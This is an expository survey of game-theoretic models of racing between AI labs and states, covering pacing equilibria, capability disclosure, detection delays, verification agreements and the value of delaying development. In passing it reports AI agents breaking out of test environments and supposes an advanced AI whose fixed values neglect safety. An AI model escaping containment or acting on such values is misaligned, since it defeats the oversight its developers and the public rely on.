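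| Hazard per year | Value of racing to each lab | Value of pacing to each lab | What the labs prefer | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3%** | 12.5 | 10 | racing | racing |
| **8%** | 7.7 | 10 | pacing | racing or pacing |
| **12%** | 5.9 | 10 | pacing | pacing |

The lower limit exists because a lab that races always gets at least as much as it would if both labs raced. Its rival can't overtake it, and the hazard is no higher than in a joint race. So if a joint race is worth more than pacing, no lab will keep pacing.

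The upper limit comes from the case of a lab slightly ahead of a rival that always races. By slowing from full speed to g, the leading lab gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard λ for as long as its lead lasts. The rival advances at full speed either way, so β does not affect this limit. When both labs slow down, each also benefits from the other's slower progress. So between 5% and 10%, the labs want to slow down together, but neither wants to do so alone.

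When two labs are exactly level, neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone, because the other still sets the frontier. Racing still drops out at 12% in the last row of the table because a plan to race in every situation includes racing when ahead, and a leader would do better to slow down. This argument for restraint would be much weaker if the labs could never see one another's progress.

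A lab also has little to lose by trying to slow down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a lab with a small lead gets 0.345 (in units of its current yearly profit) by racing at once. If it slows until its rival draws level, it gets 0.340 if the rival keeps racing and, by their formulas, 0.370 if the rival then paces as well. A leader unsure which will happen should slow down if it thinks the chance that its rival will pace is above about 17%. In the earlier one-shot game the threshold was 63%, because a lab that trusted the wrong rival could not change its mind.

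Where the labs start also matters. Once they are above the threshold, pausing stops their progress but leaves them exposed until safety catches up. With a hazard of 8%, two labs that are level with each other will wait if catching up takes less than about 2.3 years. If it takes longer, they prefer to keep racing, even though they would have paced had they started at the threshold. At 12%, they will wait up to 3.9 years. Fudenberg and Koh's other model, *Racing to Ruin*, assumes instead that the danger ends when firms stop, that stopping is irreversible, and that once the risk is high enough, each firm will stop if it sees its rival stop.

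More elaborate threats don't sustain pacing at low hazards. The labs could agree that if either one speeds up, both will race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that, within the range where racing is a credible punishment, this threat sustains permanent pacing only if each lab does at least as well by pacing as by racing, which is the condition already given.

So far the hazard has been constant. If it rises as the labs move further from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make the race worth the same to a lab. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point each year the labs race. In the example, the effective hazard is 4.2%, which is below 5%, so the labs race. They do so despite a 63% chance of a catastrophe within 20 years, because most of the danger comes late, when the lost profits are heavily discounted.

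Nobody has estimated α or β for real labs. Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold a year up to 2025, which suggests the reward for speed may be far above the 10% a year assumed here. Revenue isn't profit, and such growth can't last long, but while it does, a lab would slow down for its own sake only if it feared a very high hazard.

### What the labs' agreement leaves out

Fudenberg and Koh note that labs which counted losses beyond their own profits would find pacing easier to sustain. Labs that ignore those losses may prefer a race that is bad for everyone else.

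At a hazard of 3%, the two labs in the example get a combined 25 from racing and 20 from pacing. Suppose other people also lose X in a catastrophe, with that loss discounted at the labs' rate. In a race, the discounted probability of catastrophe is 0.03/(0.15 + 0.03), or one sixth, so outsiders expect to lose X/6. If outsiders gain nothing from the technology, racing is worse for society than pacing once X exceeds 30. It is still better than having no AI until X exceeds 150.

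If society's total benefits are always ten times the labs' profits, the two limits rise to 300 and 1,500. The labs start out earning 2 a year between them, so 1,500 is 750 years of their initial profits. If those profits were $100 billion a year, that would be $75 trillion. American agencies value preventing one death at $10 million, so $75 trillion is equivalent to 7.5 million lives. Any true catastrophe would cost more than that. At 3% a year the labs would still race, and on these figures society would have been better off without the technology.

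Labs can also prefer to slow down when society would gain more from a race. Some of the profit that a lab loses when its rival improves goes to the rival or to customers, so society's benefits may grow faster than α − β. Suppose these benefits grow by 14% a year at full speed, and the hazard is 6%. The labs prefer to pace, since racing is worth 9.1 to each and pacing is worth 10. For each unit of initial benefit, society gets 14.3 from racing and 12.5 from pacing, before counting any loss beyond the benefits themselves. A voluntary slowdown would then resemble a cartel that restricts output. But racing loses this advantage if a catastrophe causes a further loss worth more than about six years of the initial benefits, so the objection to a voluntary slowdown is serious only when the disaster would be fairly mild.

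Labs that cooperate aren't necessarily cautious either. For some parameter values, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which two labs take turns developing dangerously, and both prefer this to pacing.

### Faster safety, patience and hidden models

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. In the example with a constant hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the hazard at which pacing becomes possible from 5% to 2%, and the hazard at which racing stops being an equilibrium from 10% to 4%. At a hazard of 3%, labs that preferred racing under the lower g now prefer pacing, by 14.3 to 12.5. They give up less by pacing because they can advance almost as fast as they would in a race.

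Public money for safety research could therefore make labs' systems safer and also make labs more willing to slow down. But if the danger increases gradually with distance from the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because it keeps racing labs closer to the threshold. If the danger increases slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to one.

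A higher hazard also favours pacing, so a partial safety measure that makes racing less dangerous without raising g can lead two cautious labs to race. In the constant-hazard example, when the danger falls from 12% to 3% a year, the labs switch from safe pacing to a race that carries a 26% risk over ten years.

Patience affects the cutoffs when the hazard grows over time, but not when it is constant, because the discount rate r then cancels. In the case where the hazard rises by half a percentage point a year, lowering the discount rate from 15% to 11% raises the effective hazard from 4.2% to 5.3%, which makes pacing possible. Labs that must impress investors every few months probably behave like the less patient ones.

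Labs may also use capable models internally long before the public sees them. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, in which a new model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed delay. A lab that secretly goes from pacing to racing builds up a lead during the lag, and its rival can't take that lead away by responding later.

The longest lag at which pacing survives depends heavily on the hazard. With the same α, β, g and r as before, their condition gives:

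| Hazard per year | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| **5.2%** | 5 months |
| **5.5%** | 1 year |
| **6%** | 2.1 years |
| **8%** | 8.2 years |

Below 5%, pacing fails even without a lag. From 10% upwards, it can continue despite a lag of any length. Secrecy undermines pacing most when the labs only slightly prefer it, because a modest hidden lead is then enough to make cheating worthwhile. At 8%, a lag of a few months would hardly matter.

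These figures assume that the new model is harmless until the lab deploys it. The Hugging Face attack began in a test environment, so some of the danger can come before deployment. A lab that took this danger into account would have less reason to race in secret, but its rival would also face a risk it could not see. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working in the labs could shorten the lag by reporting progress before deployment. But racing is an equilibrium at every lag in their model, so labs that already expect each other to race could keep racing even with evaluators present.

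## What labs can see of one another

Outside evaluators could show a lab how close its rival is. A lab that learns its rival is far behind can take the time to be careful, but one that learns its rival is close might cut its safety work to go faster.

### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) introduced a model of this problem that later work still uses. Each lab has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so safety slows it down. The lab with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe.

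A lab values its own success at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Enmity, e, is how much the lab dislikes a rival's win. If e is 0, the lab doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe.

Suppose two labs know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. By going just below that level, it would expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore undercuts the leader if

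s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety that doesn't provoke this response:

leader's safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the catastrophe risk is 60%. To win, the laggard would have to lower its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a payoff of 0.2. It would get the same payoff by losing, which is worth half of the leader's 0.4. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could win with 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing. Once the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can win with full safety.

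If enmity rises to 1, the same lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. The labs' absolute capabilities don't affect the risk, so two very advanced labs that are nearly level are as dangerous as two primitive labs separated by the same gap.

### Why ignorance can be safer

Armstrong and colleagues compare this public setting with two others. In the private setting, each lab knows only its own capability. In the other, a lab doesn't know even its own capability, perhaps because nobody yet knows which methods will work. In all three, each lab's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is high, differences in capability usually matter more than anything a lab can gain by neglecting safety.

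With two labs, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(2e) if neither knows its own or the other's capability, and c/(1 + e) if each knows only its own, again capped at 1. The table gives the resulting catastrophe risks when enmity is 0.5.

| Range of capability (µ) | Neither lab knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| **1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
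| **2** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **4** | 0% | 5% | 12% |

A lab that knows nothing about its own or its rivals' capability has an even chance of being ahead and no particular reason to gamble on low safety. Knowing that it is weak gives a lab a reason to gamble, and with a capability of 0.3 it chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

When µ is large, private knowledge is fairly safe because a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires both labs to be weak. The probability that both are weak falls as 1/µ². Under public knowledge, the danger comes from labs being close in capability, and the probability of that falls only as 1/µ. At an enmity of 0.5, the two settings are equally dangerous when µ is about 1.67.

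The paper's abstract says that danger rises the more the labs know, but its results don't fully support this. At low µ and low enmity, revealing both labs' capabilities is safer than letting each lab know only its own. Labs can't be in the safest column, where they don't know even their own capabilities, because they test their own models. Real labs are somewhere between the other two columns, since they can study a rival's released products but not the systems it is still developing.

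### When a small lead decides the race

In the model so far, the lab with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Their model has two states, and a state with a performance lead of k wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × k))

The number m measures decisiveness, or how much a small lead improves the odds. A lab with a lead of 0.2 wins 60% of the time if m is 2, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

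Consider two equally capable states that know they are equal. If one cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by m/4 points. Winning is worth e × s more to it than losing. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, which matters in the half of cases where it wins. Setting (m/4) × e × s equal to 1/2 gives

s = 2 / (m × e)

With an enmity of 0.9 and an m of 6, each state's safety is 0.37 and the risk of disaster is 63%. Solving the equations for unequal states too gives these risks when both capabilities are public:

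| Gap in capability | m = 2 | m = 6 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0% | 63% | 89% |
| **0.5** | 5% | 46% | 54% |
| **1** | 5% | 10% | 4% |

When small leads are decisive, news of a small gap is dangerous, while news of a large one is reassuring because the laggard can't easily catch up. When luck matters more, neither kind of news makes much difference, although a state that knows it is behind takes slightly more risk than it would in an even race.

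Averaged over all possible gaps, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is low. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with a µ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, private information becomes safer once m passes 6. But in the limit where the better performer always wins, disclosure makes little difference to the risk, which the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues put at about 49.5% in both settings.

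These results assume that only the winner's safety matters. If the loser's tests are equally dangerous, each state has less reason to be careful, because a reckless rival can ruin its success. With an enmity of 0.9 and no information about capabilities, states then choose 45% less safety, unless they were already choosing the maximum.

### Missiles, satellites and the atomic bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with arms races. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. When the United States learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

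An inspection in 1957 might have prevented some of that rush. But the United States kept building missiles for several years after learning how far ahead it was, and had built more than 1,000 by 1965. The model predicts instead that a leader who knows its lead is this large will relax. Politicians may have found it hard to stop a programme that already had money and supporters.

The paper's example of news that provokes a close rival is the launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. The United States then gave its own satellite programme higher priority and reached orbit four months later. The case is better evidence about speed than about danger, because a failed satellite launch did not threaten both countries.

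Work on the atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, American officials could forecast fairly accurately when a bomb would be ready. Spending rose sharply and secrecy increased. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

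If AI follows the same course, disclosing capabilities will be safer early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, than later, when everyone can see what remains to be done. Researchers can already predict fairly well how some kinds of performance improve with more compute. This suggests AI has moved some way towards the later stage, though predictable progress doesn't by itself mean that a small lead will decide the race.

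A large gap can also be dangerous, depending on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2021) finds that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that when enmity is high, the finding reverses and a larger gap means more risk. A state that sees defeat as intolerable may gamble because it knows it is losing.

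Evidence that a rival is far behind is most useful to the leader just before deployment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "suicide region" in which players deploy at an expected loss because they fear being second. If monitoring proved that the rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader would have no reason to deploy early and could wait until deployment was worth the risk. The proof would have to be convincing, because a leader that underestimated its rival would lose everything it had hoped to gain by waiting.

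### Knowing when a rival has stopped

A lab can also watch whether its rival is still developing, which is simpler than watching its capability. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, studies this setting and assumes that stopping is permanent and that the danger ends once both labs have stopped. Until then, active labs advance at the same speed and the more advanced lab's technology determines the hazard rate. Profits from the existing technology continue afterwards.

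Suppose a lab is level with a rival that has already stopped. Scaling for a little longer raises all its future profits by some proportion, and it risks losing all of them at the hazard rate. The lab should stop when

proportional profit growth from further scaling ≤ hazard rate

The discount rate cancels out again. If another year would raise profits by 30%, the lab continues when the hazard is 20% a year and stops when it is 40%.

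This rule gives an upper bound on how far the technology can go when each lab sees immediately that the other has stopped. The bound is the point at which a lab would stop if its rival had stopped at the same level. Either lab can stop there and know that the other will follow, without having to trust a promise. Both can work this out in advance, so neither goes further. The lower bound is the point at which a lab would stop if its rival had never advanced. A lab whose rival has advanced has at least as much to gain from scaling, so the last lab to stop won't stop before that point.

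The bounds can be far apart. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, labs compete for market share, and each lab's potential revenue grows at 30% a year as it scales. A lab that pulls slightly ahead of an equal rival also wins customers, which adds another 50%. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at 40% a year.

| | Time of stopping | Total catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Best for the two labs together** | 1.0 years | 22% |
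| **Lower bound with competition** | 1.9 years | 44% |
| **Upper bound with competition** | 3.5 years | 78% |

If both labs advance together, their market shares don't change, so jointly they gain only the 30%. Each hopes to take the other 50% from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the equilibrium for these values when one lab chooses its stopping time first, and find that both labs stop at the upper bound. Perfect visibility ends their race, but by then a catastrophe is more likely than not.

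### When news arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a lab learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. A lab that stops first then loses ground while its rival, unaware, keeps racing and creating danger. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although labs that already expect each other to stop may still do so.

They work out how long this delay must be in a simpler case. Profits again grow at rate α with a lab's own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's, and the constant hazard λ is higher than α. With a discount rate of r, racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

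(λ − α + β) / (r × α)

In their example, α is 0.5, β is 0.25, r is 0.1 and the hazard λ is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of catastrophe within the first year. The delay in detecting a stop has to average more than 15 years before two labs can be stuck in an endless race. If the hazard is 0.6 a year instead, the limit is seven years. So when two labs are sure that both would rather stop together, a delay of a few months won't keep them racing forever.

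A delay in detecting that a rival has stopped can still make labs stop late. Each lab would prefer to stop second, because it gains ground while its rival is stopped, so both hold out for a while. When detection is fast, holding out gains little, and the extra danger soon outweighs that gain. Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot past the upper bound then shrinks roughly in proportion to the average detection delay.

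### Faster detection and limited trust

So far, each lab has had the great advantage of knowing that the other is rational. If a rival might instead be a lab that never stops, whatever it sees, then trust means the probability that the rival is willing to stop.

If detection takes two years on average in the same example, every equilibrium is a race that ends in catastrophe when trust is below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, willing labs may stop together immediately, but they may also race forever. Above 17%, a lab facing a rival that intends to race until it sees a stop would do better to stop first. Two willing labs might still both hold out, but the probability falls quickly as trust rises, to at most about 4% when trust is 50%.

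These thresholds are low because the assumed hazard is very high, at 1. With a hazard of 0.6, labs race in every equilibrium when trust is below about 38%.

Faster detection makes stopping first less costly for a willing lab, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also makes waiting for proof less costly, so a lab that was going to stop on an agreed date may let its rival stop first. The table shows both effects when trust is 8.3%. Payoffs are multiples of a lab's current yearly profit, and racing forever is worth 1.18.

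| Average time to notice a stop | Stop now, as a willing rival does | Wait for proof while a willing rival stops | Stop first while a willing rival waits for proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4 years** | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| **1 year** | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| **3 months** | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 |

With a four-year delay, a lab that expects a willing rival to stop today does best by stopping today as well, because waiting for proof would mean years of extra danger. With a one-year delay, waiting is worth 1.65, so labs would not keep an agreement to stop on the same day. No lab wants to stop first either, because that is worth only 1.07. Every equilibrium is then an endless race, even though the labs can see more of one another than with the four-year delay.

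With a three-month delay, stopping first is worth 1.31, more than racing, so one lab can stop and the other, if willing, will follow. In this example, early stopping is possible only when the average delay is above about 2.3 years or below about seven months. Even at three months it isn't guaranteed, because in the worst equilibrium two willing labs race forever with a probability of up to 56%.

In the example, the reversal occurs only in a narrow range of trust: faster detection can do this damage only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. The example's discount rate is also too low for the model's conditions, which require r to be greater than α − β. With values that meet the conditions (a hazard of 0.4, an α of 0.3, a β of 0.25 and an r of 0.1), the reversal still appears, but only when trust is between about 29% and 33%. The reversal is therefore a poor argument against monitoring in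 general, but a good reason for labs with little trust to agree in advance on who stops first.

All of this depends on the danger ending when the labs stop. If the technology they have already built stays dangerous, stopping only prevents the hazard from increasing further. Suppose the discount rate is 10%, and another year of scaling would raise profits by 20% and the yearly hazard by five percentage points. The labs would stop, by Fudenberg and Koh's formula, if the present hazard were 10%, but continue if it were 40%, because they would have little future left to protect. In that case, showing each lab that the other had stopped wouldn't help much.

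### Verification between states

Governments may also not know what their own labs are doing. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (October 2026) models two rival states that first decide how closely to supervise their AI industries. Then, until AGI arrives, they repeatedly choose whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret.

A state with weak domestic oversight can't prove that it is complying with an international agreement, even if it is. Its rival may then refuse to hold back, and both may settle for a race in which neither can see what the other is doing, though neither prefers it. RAND therefore treats registers of computing power, licences, audits and incident reports as both domestic regulation and preparation for such an agreement. How well the agreement can work depends on the state that finds openness more burdensome, so one state may benefit from helping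 its rival build the means of inspection.

Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating without inspection, but it doesn't deter a state that cheats to get ahead and expects to add little danger. To deter that state, the other state must be able to detect the cheating and punish it.

The threat of punishment deters cheating less as AGI approaches. In an invented example, a secret advance is worth 10 units to the cheater. The rival has a 50% chance of discovering it after one month. If it does, it ends the agreement, and the cheater loses 1 unit for each month left before AGI arrives. With 36 months to go, the expected loss is 0.5 × 35 = 17.5 units, which exceeds the gain. With 12 months to go, it is only 5.5, so cheating is worthwhile. Even if discovery after one month were certain, cheating would bring a net gain once fewer than 11 months remained.

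If both states knew exactly when AGI would arrive, the agreement would fail much sooner. Both would expect it to collapse near that date, so the threat to end it would be weak just before then, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Uncertainty about the date helps sustain the agreement, but less so as both states become convinced that AGI is near.

RAND proposes linking what a state receives after AGI arrives to how it behaved beforehand. In the example, a fine of 20, collected after arrival from any state caught cheating, would be enough to deter cheating at any date. The fine would be hard to collect from a state that has just won control of the world's most powerful technology. RAND recommends preparing such measures early, while the older threats can still support them.

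Verification can also become harder while AI development is paused. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which a leading country pauses and a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch up, partly because it has less to copy as it gets closer. During the pause, however, both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months. After two years, a secret programme would need only 5.7 months to reach the level at which the leader paused.

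In Gan's example, the agreement holds as long as the leader would have at least 6.9 months to respond. Below that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth to one of the countries. The agreement reaches that limit after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't work even at the start. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up when the pause begins, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

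These dates depend on assumed national payoffs and an invented growth path for the follower, so they aren't forecasts. They show why a five-year pause needs more than the inspection system that was adequate on its first day. The countries would have to limit compute growth, make inspections cheaper or respond faster.

### When disclosure raises welfare

Lowering the risk of catastrophe helps, but a race leaves society better off only if the risk is below the acceptance cutoff. With the earlier values of 100 for a success and 900 for the loss from a catastrophe, that cutoff is 10%. In the model from Armstrong and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, revealing both labs' capabilities lowers the risk from 56% to 42% and raises social welfare from −456 to −317. Society would still be much better off without the race.

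With a µ of 4, the same disclosure between labs raises the risk from 4.7% to 12% and lowers welfare from 53 to −20, making an acceptable race unacceptable. These figures leave out any change in when the technology arrives.

Monitors could confirm that a lab is respecting a speed limit without reporting how close it is to its rival, much as an auditor checks a company's accounts without passing its plans to competitors. Rivals that are nearly level would get the assurance they need to slow down without learning how close the race is, which is the information most likely to make them speed up. RAND recommends developing inspection methods that keep sensitive information confidential, which would also make states more willing to accept inspectors.

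Labs won't volunteer the right information. A lab with a large lead may benefit from proving it, while one that is barely ahead has good reason to keep quiet. Either may also exaggerate, as Khrushchev did, so a claim that nobody can check may do more harm than saying nothing. Publishing the research behind a lead informs rivals but also helps them catch up.

Labs also won't always pay for monitoring that is worth having. In the first two-lab example, moving from a race to careful development raises the labs' combined payoff by 18 and everyone else's by 42. If inspectors could enforce that change at a cost of 30, the labs would refuse to pay for them, since the cost exceeds their own gain. Society as a whole, labs included, would still gain 30 after the cost of inspection, provided careful development didn't delay the benefits by much.

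## When slowing down lowers risk, and by how much

A slower race gives safety researchers more time, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use longer before safer ones replace them. Which effect is larger depends on where the danger comes from.

Some danger builds up each month that a lab has a capable system, because somebody may steal it or it may break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Economists call this state risk. Transition risk comes with each advance. When a lab first trains a more capable model, the model may behave in ways nobody foresaw, whether the lab trains it this year or next.

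Suppose, with invented numbers, that labs will introduce ten more generations of AI. Each carries a one-off 2% risk of catastrophe, plus 0.5% for every year until the next generation replaces it. The table shows the total risk when safety research reduces both risks by a fixed percentage each year.

| Yearly fall in danger | New generation every year | New generation every two years |
|---|---|---|
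| **0%** | 22.1% | 25.9% |
| **5%** | 18.2% | 17.8% |
| **10%** | 15.0% | 12.7% |

The slower schedule adds ten years of exposure, and without safety progress that is its only effect. If safety progress is fast, each generation arrives in a better-prepared world, which more than makes up for the added exposure.

### The case for faster progress

The economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that people who want humanity to survive should often welcome faster technological progress. In the first model that Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) present in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Total danger is then the sum, over all levels of technology, of

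hazard rate at that level × time spent there

Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level, which halves the total hazard. If the next few levels are more dangerous than today's, people will see the hazard rate rise sooner and may conclude that speed is making things worse, even though the total has fallen. Stopping for good is the worst choice, because with a hazard rate stuck at 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost none of lasting 10,000.

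Speed helps only if technology eventually becomes safe enough for the total to be finite. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain at any speed. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that people who expect such a safe future have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner base their answer on wealth. In their second model,

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, which also sets how much people could consume, and x is the share of that amount they do consume. They give up the rest for safety. A poor society consumes everything, so its hazard rate rises as technology advances. A richer one gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so a sensible planner gives up a growing share and the hazard rate eventually falls.

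Humanity then has some chance of surviving indefinitely if two conditions hold. First, β must be larger than α, so that a society can make itself safer by spending all its further growth on safety. Second, the value of extra consumption must fall fast enough, which in Jones's notation means that γ must be above 1.

In their simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today, rises for about 25 years and then declines. Humanity has a 65% chance of never causing its own destruction. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is real but small compared with the risks people discuss for AI, and it could not justify a race that itself added even a 1% risk.

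Transition risk weakens the case further. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level. Total danger therefore doubles if ζ is 2, stays the same if ζ is 1 and falls by 29% if ζ is 0.5.

Good policy makes speed less dangerous, because a planner who sees more danger in a given year spends more on safety. Once that spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's figures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that this form of the model favours speed, because it assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. This is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not of protective equipment that every laboratory must buy.

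In the abstract of a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate can be finite if danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. It is still above zero as long as present technology carries any risk.

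### Why an AI race is a different kind of speed

These results apply to a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects danger speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a counterexample, in which safety measures improve with time at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. Let the hazard rate be A × (1 + t)^(−2), where A is the level of technology and the second factor is the effect of safety measures at time t. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, total danger over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, total danger is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

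Labs in a race speed up AI capability without speeding up legislation or the training of inspectors, so they are closer to the counterexample. A comment on an earlier draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cites AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people and gains more from extra computing power than work on safe AI. If he is right, general economic growth could also make AI more dangerous.

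Wealth also lowers risk only if somebody acts to improve safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that formulas of this kind describe an economy with humans in charge. An advanced AI running the economy might take the danger into account, but if its values became fixed before anyone understood that consumption was dangerous, it might never adopt the necessary safety measures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure can reverse their result. They don't oppose regulation, and they argue for growth partly because it brings strict safety rules sooner.

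### The value of a month

In Gan's model, capability and safety knowledge advance separately during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do all of a lab's coding and ends when it outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed the period lasts 18 months. Each lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of the compute used for it. By the end of the period, AI makes research ten times as productive as it was at the start.

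The hazard rate is

(state danger + step danger × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

State danger builds up while a lab has a system at a given capability level, and step danger builds up as the lab moves to the next level. Both grow with capability, and each makes up half of the total danger at full speed. Safety knowledge, S, grows by 0.086 a month, which is enough to remove about 8% of the remaining danger each month.

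The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard rate summed over the whole period, and the catastrophe risk is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% risk corresponds to an H of 1.39, or 139%. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the amount by which arriving a month later reduces H. At full speed, the extra safety knowledge from a month's delay removes 10.8 percentage points of H and the longer exposure adds 2.6, so V is about 8.3 points when calculated from unrounded figures.

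V is negative when exposure adds more risk than knowledge removes. If safety researchers learn nothing, V is negative at every speed, and neither racing labs nor labs under a joint limit would slow down. Gan's formulas imply that if the risk at full speed is still 75%, researchers must remove at least about 2% of the remaining danger each month for a slightly slower pace to help.

A quick takeoff also makes delay less valuable. If the period lasts nine months instead of 18 but carries the same 75% risk, each month is more dangerous. Each month of delay then adds 6.4 points of risk through exposure instead of 2.6, while the contribution of knowledge hardly changes.

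The effect of a pause on risk also depends on when it happens. The next table applies the formulas to a one-month pause in which labs stop capability research and compute growth but continue safety research. Danger is in percentage points of cumulative hazard.

| Pause begins after | Danger added during the pause | Danger removed afterwards | Total catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No pause** | – | – | 75.0% |
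| **0 months** | 0.2 | 11.4 | 72.0% |
| **11 months** | 1.3 | 10.4 | 72.6% |
| **15 months** | 5.1 | 8.6 | 74.1% |
| **17 months** | 17.6 | 5.4 | 77.9% |

After about 16 months, a short pause raises the risk, because labs would be holding very dangerous systems with little development left to make safer. This is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause at the end. He expects researchers to learn much faster once they have the finished system, while Gan's baseline keeps the rate of learning constant. The model also stops at the end of the race, so it leaves out deployment, when real labs would still need what they had learned late.

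### Three labs and a common rule

In the baseline, three labs race. Each has a business worth 1 if it survives, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3. A one-year lead over two level rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 55%. The labs discount the future at 3% a year, or 0.25% a month.

If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, no lab gains or loses ground, and delay costs the labs only the discounting. The share that maximises their joint payoff is the one at which

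V = r

where r is the monthly discount rate. A lab choosing alone adds only 1/N of the industry's hazard, where N is the number of labs, so it counts only V/N as the benefit of its own delay. By waiting a month, it gives up r in discounting and also some of its chance of winning the prize. Setting the benefit equal to the loss and multiplying by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half). The right side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. To wait another month, a racing lab therefore requires a reduction in hazard 33 times as large as the labs would require if they decided together.

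| | Compute for research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three racing labs** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Common rule, at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

If all labs also put 25% of their compute into safety, the risk under a common rule falls to 4.1%.

The 75% is an assumption that Gan takes from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which also puts the risk at 40% if labs have to make a case that their systems are safe. To set the rate of safety learning, Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to the same 40%. He also assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research, and chooses κ so that they do in the model. The calibration therefore shows how the risk and the labs' choices would change if everything else in the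 scenario were right, but it isn't evidence that a race carries a 75% risk.

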